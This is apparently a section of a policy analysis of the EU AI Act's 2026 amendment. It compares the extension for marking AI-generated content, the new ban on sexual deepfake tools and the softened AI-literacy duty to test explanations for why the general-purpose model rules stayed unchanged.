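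### Why silence proves little

Companies' silence is weak evidence that they were content. Suppose that 90% of companies that are satisfied with a rule ask for no change, and that 60% of those that dislike it also keep quiet because they expect to lose. Someone who began by thinking a company equally likely to be satisfied or dissatisfied, and then learned that it had asked for nothing, should raise the probability that it is satisfied from 50% to only 60%:

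0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

The percentages are invented, but CCIA is a real example of the problem. It complained about the threshold two months before its January paper, which did not mention it even though the figure had not changed. Someone who read only the January paper might conclude that CCIA's members did not object to the threshold. CCIA more likely left the complaint out because it wanted a quick agreement. It urged legislators to "focus strictly on targeted improvements" and to settle the high-risk dates well before August.

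Companies unhappy with the threshold or with details of the code could also wait and hope for changes through a Commission decision or the reviews of the code and of the EU's digital laws. The CV firm had only the amendment, because no later review could have moved a deadline in August 2026. It therefore made sense for associations that represent both kinds of company to use the amendment to seek a later deadline.

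This doesn't explain every omission. Only Parliament and the Council could remove one of the four systemic-risk duties or postpone the Commission's power to fine model providers, which was due to begin on the same day as the high-risk rules. A company that wanted the fines to start later therefore had as much reason to hurry as the CV firm. The chief executives asked for a pause on the model rules in their letter of July 2025, and the unsigned lobbying paper of 2026 also called for one. Yet none of the three associations that published papers in early 2026 asked for more time before the fines on model providers began, although BDI asked for this for high-risk systems.

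## What the treatment of other provisions in the same law shows

The 2026 amendment also changed provisions outside the high-risk and model rules. It gave some companies more time to mark AI-generated content, banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, and softened companies' duty to teach their staff about AI. The competing explanations imply different treatment of these provisions, so the changes offer a way to test those explanations.

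### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read, so that others can detect that AI made or altered it. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* gives watermarks and metadata (information stored with the file) as examples. The requirement was due to start on 2 August 2026, the original date for Annex III systems.

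The marking duty is a good comparison for the model rules because it applies to many of the same companies. Google, for example, makes both the Gemini model and the app that generates text and images with it. Each set of rules also has its own voluntary code of practice that companies can rely on. But in November 2025 the model rules already applied and their code was finished. The marking duty was still more than eight months from applying, and the law firm Morrison Foerster did not expect the marking code until May or June 2026.

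### What the leaked draft postponed

A working draft of the Commission's proposal that leaked in early November 2025 included relief from the marking rules. The draft contained a one-year grace period, but reports differ on which rules it covered. PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, described one grace period for the most advanced AI models and another for generative AI already on the market, although the Financial Times itself had written that the first was for high-risk uses of AI. In *Big Tech may win reprieve as EU mulls easing AI rules*, Foo wrote for Reuters that authorities could impose penalties only from 2 August 2027, but did not specify for which breaches.

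According to *EU's 'Digital Omnibus on AI' points to pragmatic fixes* (2025), by the law firm CMS, generative AI providers would have had a year to add watermarking to systems already on the market, and penalties for breaking the marking rule in Article 50(2) would have started on 2 August 2027. *AI Act changes*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, adds that the delay in penalties would have covered new systems as well.

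The law firms are probably right, because they name the specific duty and their account explains why Reuters described two forms of relief. Agence Europe's *With its 'Digital Omnibus', Commission wants to reopen GDPR* dates the draft to 31 October and mentions no high-risk delay in its summary. Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the draft did not "stop the clock" for the AI Act. The Financial Times may have seen a different version, since the Commission had not yet made a final decision.

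If so, Commission officials wrote relief for generative AI into the draft before they added the high-risk delay, which they had been discussing since June. They must then have added the delay in the 19 days before publication.

The draft also shows that officials were considering postponing fines separately from duties. The 2024 law had already done this for model providers, in the version of Article 113 quoted in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025). Officials could have given these providers a second year without fines. Of these accounts of the draft, only PYMNTS mentions a year's relief for advanced models, apparently by mistake. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that the Commission's powers over providers of new models were still due to begin in August 2026.

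### From twelve months to four

The relief for marking became smaller at each later stage.

| Stage | Deadline for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Start for new systems | Freeze on fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 law | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Leaked draft, October 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2026 | Until 2 August 2027 |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | 2 February 2027 | 2 August 2026 | None |
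| Final law, July 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |

Under the final law, a provider that launched an image generator in March 2026 had until 2 December to mark its output, while one that launched in September had to do so from the first day. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, notes that the extension does not cover other transparency duties, such as those for deepfakes and for systems that interact directly with people.

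The extension fits the idea that rules kept their dates when companies had a finished code and were delayed when they didn't, but the deepfake duty does not. People and companies that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. This duty kept its date even though the same unfinished code was meant to cover it. Morrison Foerster found it unclear why the Commission had postponed only one paragraph of Article 50, and wanted the whole article to wait for the code and guidelines.

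Legislators probably granted the extension because providers needed time for engineering work. The European Commission justified it by the need to add marking technology to existing systems, whereas someone who publishes a deepfake can simply label it. By the time the duty started to apply, the Commission had published guidelines and a voluntary code on marking existed, yet legislators still gave existing systems four more months. The unfinished code can therefore be only part of the reason.

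The Commission's proposal left the model rules unchanged but offered large American companies more time to mark AI-generated content. This extension counts against the view that the EU refused relief whenever a rule mainly burdened such companies.

The size of the extension fits that view better. Between the leaked draft and the proposal, the Commission halved the extra time for marking and dropped the freeze on fines, while apparently adding a delay of up to 16 months for high-risk systems. Parliament and the Council then cut the marking extension by another third but gave high-risk providers the longest delay available. Legislators may have treated the two differently because they were more generous to European industry or more worried about deepfakes. Several governments, including Poland's, had opposed any extension for marking.

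### A new ban in a simplification law

The Commission proposed no new ban. Spain suggested one during the negotiations, and the final law prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The ban followed a scandal in which users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made sexual images of real people. In the law, the European Parliament and Council cited the "widespread use" of systems that generate such material, but did not name Grok.

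A provider breaks the ban by selling a "nudification" app, which turns ordinary photographs of people into nude ones. The provider of a general image generator can also break the ban if it lacks adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such images without significant technical changes. Safeguards can include training the system to refuse these requests and filtering its output. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such images. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, and fines can reach EUR 35 million or 7% of turnover, more than double the limits under the high-risk rules and the model rules.

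Some governments worried that the ban would slow the negotiations. In February comments collected by the Council of the EU, Finland opposed adding new bans because companies needed to know well before August which rules would apply. Belgium supported Spain's aim but did not want it to delay the amendment, and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing EU law. Legislators added the ban anyway and still finished in time. The European Commission's headline announcing the May agreement mentioned the ban alongside the simpler rules.

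Legislators were therefore able to add a new subject to the negotiations despite the deadline, and to add duties even though the amendment was called a simplification. They could also have tightened or loosened the model rules if enough of them had wanted to. But the ban on the apps was easier to argue for, because the victims were real people whose pictures others had misused, and hardly anyone would defend the apps in public. A minister would have had more trouble explaining to voters why the computing threshold for models mattered.

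### A duty already in force

The duty on staff "AI literacy", the knowledge needed to make informed decisions about AI, had applied since February 2025. The Commission proposed to remove this duty from companies and instead require the Commission and the member states to encourage training. Slaughter and May called the change "a little surprising" because the duty already applied, but noted that critics had found the duty too vague.

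The Council's February draft still followed the Commission's approach. Estonia objected that every job now requires digital skills, and proposed that governments help companies meet the duty instead of taking it over. The final law is close to Estonia's proposal. Companies keep a weaker duty, and the Commission and governments help them with training, information and practical examples.

The CV-screening firm must therefore still take steps to teach its staff about AI, but it does not break the law if an employee finishes a course and still doesn't understand the subject. Unlike the delay to the high-risk rules, this change is permanent.

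The Commission was willing to abolish a duty that had applied for nine months, much longer than the model rules had. The model rules therefore can't have been impossible to change just because they were already in force.

However, softening a duty is simpler than suspending one. A company that trained its staff more thoroughly than the softened AI literacy duty requires has lost some money, whereas a pause would have made model providers' duties stop and start again. The literacy change is therefore a better precedent for trimming the model rules than for pausing them.

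### Comparing the explanations

In the table below, "predicts" means we would expect the change if the explanation were the main reason for the EU's choices. "Does not predict" means we would expect something else, and "silent" means we would have no clear expectation. The last row covers the rival claim that American pressure produced the relief in the amendment.

| Explanation | More time to mark content | Ban on sexual deepfakes | Softer literacy duty |
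|---|---|---|---|
| Standards and other support were not ready | Predicts | Does not predict | Silent |
| The model rules already applied | Silent | Silent | Does not predict |
| Model providers had a finished code | Predicts | Silent | Silent |
| The rules burden different industries | Does not predict | Silent | Predicts |
| Relief for models would look like surrender | Does not predict | Silent | Silent |
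| The Commission protected its AI Office | Does not predict | Silent | Silent |
| American pressure produced the relief | Predicts | Does not predict | Silent |

**Standards and other support.** The rating for the marking rule assumes that codes and guidelines count as support. If only harmonised standards count, as in the narrow version of the Commission's argument about high-risk systems, the rating should be "silent". The ban is harder to reconcile with this explanation. From December 2026, the provider of an image generator must judge for itself which safeguards are "reasonable and adequate", and the ban applies even if no standard exists to guide it. A defender of the explanation could reply that the harm was too urgent for the ban to wait and that filters for the banned images already exist. That is a sensible reason for the ban, but it means that legislators are willing to impose a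 loosely worded duty without detailed instructions when they care enough about the harm.

**Rules already in force.** The marking duty had not yet taken effect, so its date was easy to change, which could count as a correct prediction for this explanation. But legislators left the fines on model providers and the deadline for older models alone, even though these also lay in the future. A future date makes a delay possible but doesn't explain why anyone would want one, so "silent" is a fairer mark. The literacy duty would also be marked "silent" if the explanation covered only pauses.

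**The finished code.** The treatment of the marking duty supports this explanation less than it seems to, because the deepfake duty was covered by the same unfinished code but kept its date. One could defend the explanation by saying that an unfinished code matters only when compliance takes a lot of engineering. That is plausible and would also fit the high-risk rules, but it adds a condition after the result is known.

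**Different industries.** Large American companies are prominent among the providers that must mark content, so under this explanation we would expect no extension. But the burden is less concentrated than under the systemic-risk duties, because it also falls on Mistral and on small European firms that build image generators on other companies' models. If those firms were the reason for the extension, the explanation should be rated "predicts" here. The literacy duty is a clearer case, since it applied to companies throughout the economy and the Commission expected its removal to save more than any other change. Parliament and the Council still gave companies less relief from it than the Commission had proposed.

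If EU officials kept the rules for models to avoid appearing to surrender to Washington, they should also have hesitated to give American companies more time to mark AI-generated content, especially a year without fines. They could answer that a few months for a technical change hardly look like surrender, whereas the US government had attacked the code for models directly. If so, the explanation applies only to rules that Washington had singled out, and the extra time for marking is not evidence for or against it.

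**The AI Office.** Under the amendment, the AI Office enforces the marking duty against companies that make both the model and the system, as Google does. The Commission postponed part of its own office's new work by proposing an extension, as it did with the high-risk delay. The extension is short and leaves new systems within the office's reach, so a defender of this explanation could fairly change the mark to "silent".

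**American pressure** is most plausible as an explanation for the changes to the marking rules, especially in the leaked draft, which offered the most relief. But American companies then lost most of that relief, and legislators added a ban on nudification that American image generators must obey. The ban is only a weak test of this explanation, because Washington had little reason to use its influence to defend nudification apps.

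Three provisions are too few to support a count of correct predictions, and changing two or three disputed marks would change the ranking. The marks also give equal weight to a four-month extension and a new ban, although these differ in size and in why legislators adopted them.

The provisions are also not independent, because the same negotiators settled them in one package under the same deadline. A government that disliked the marking extension might have accepted four months in return for the ban or something else it wanted. If so, the final dates reflect a trade as well as views on marking, and the published texts do not record such trades.

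The marking duty also shows how hard it is to separate causes that occur together. In November 2025 the duty had not started, its code of practice was unfinished, and providers faced real engineering work. Any of these could explain why providers got more time. So could lobbying, since many of them were large American companies. A cleaner test would need a rule that differed from the model rules in only one of these respects, and the amendment contains none.
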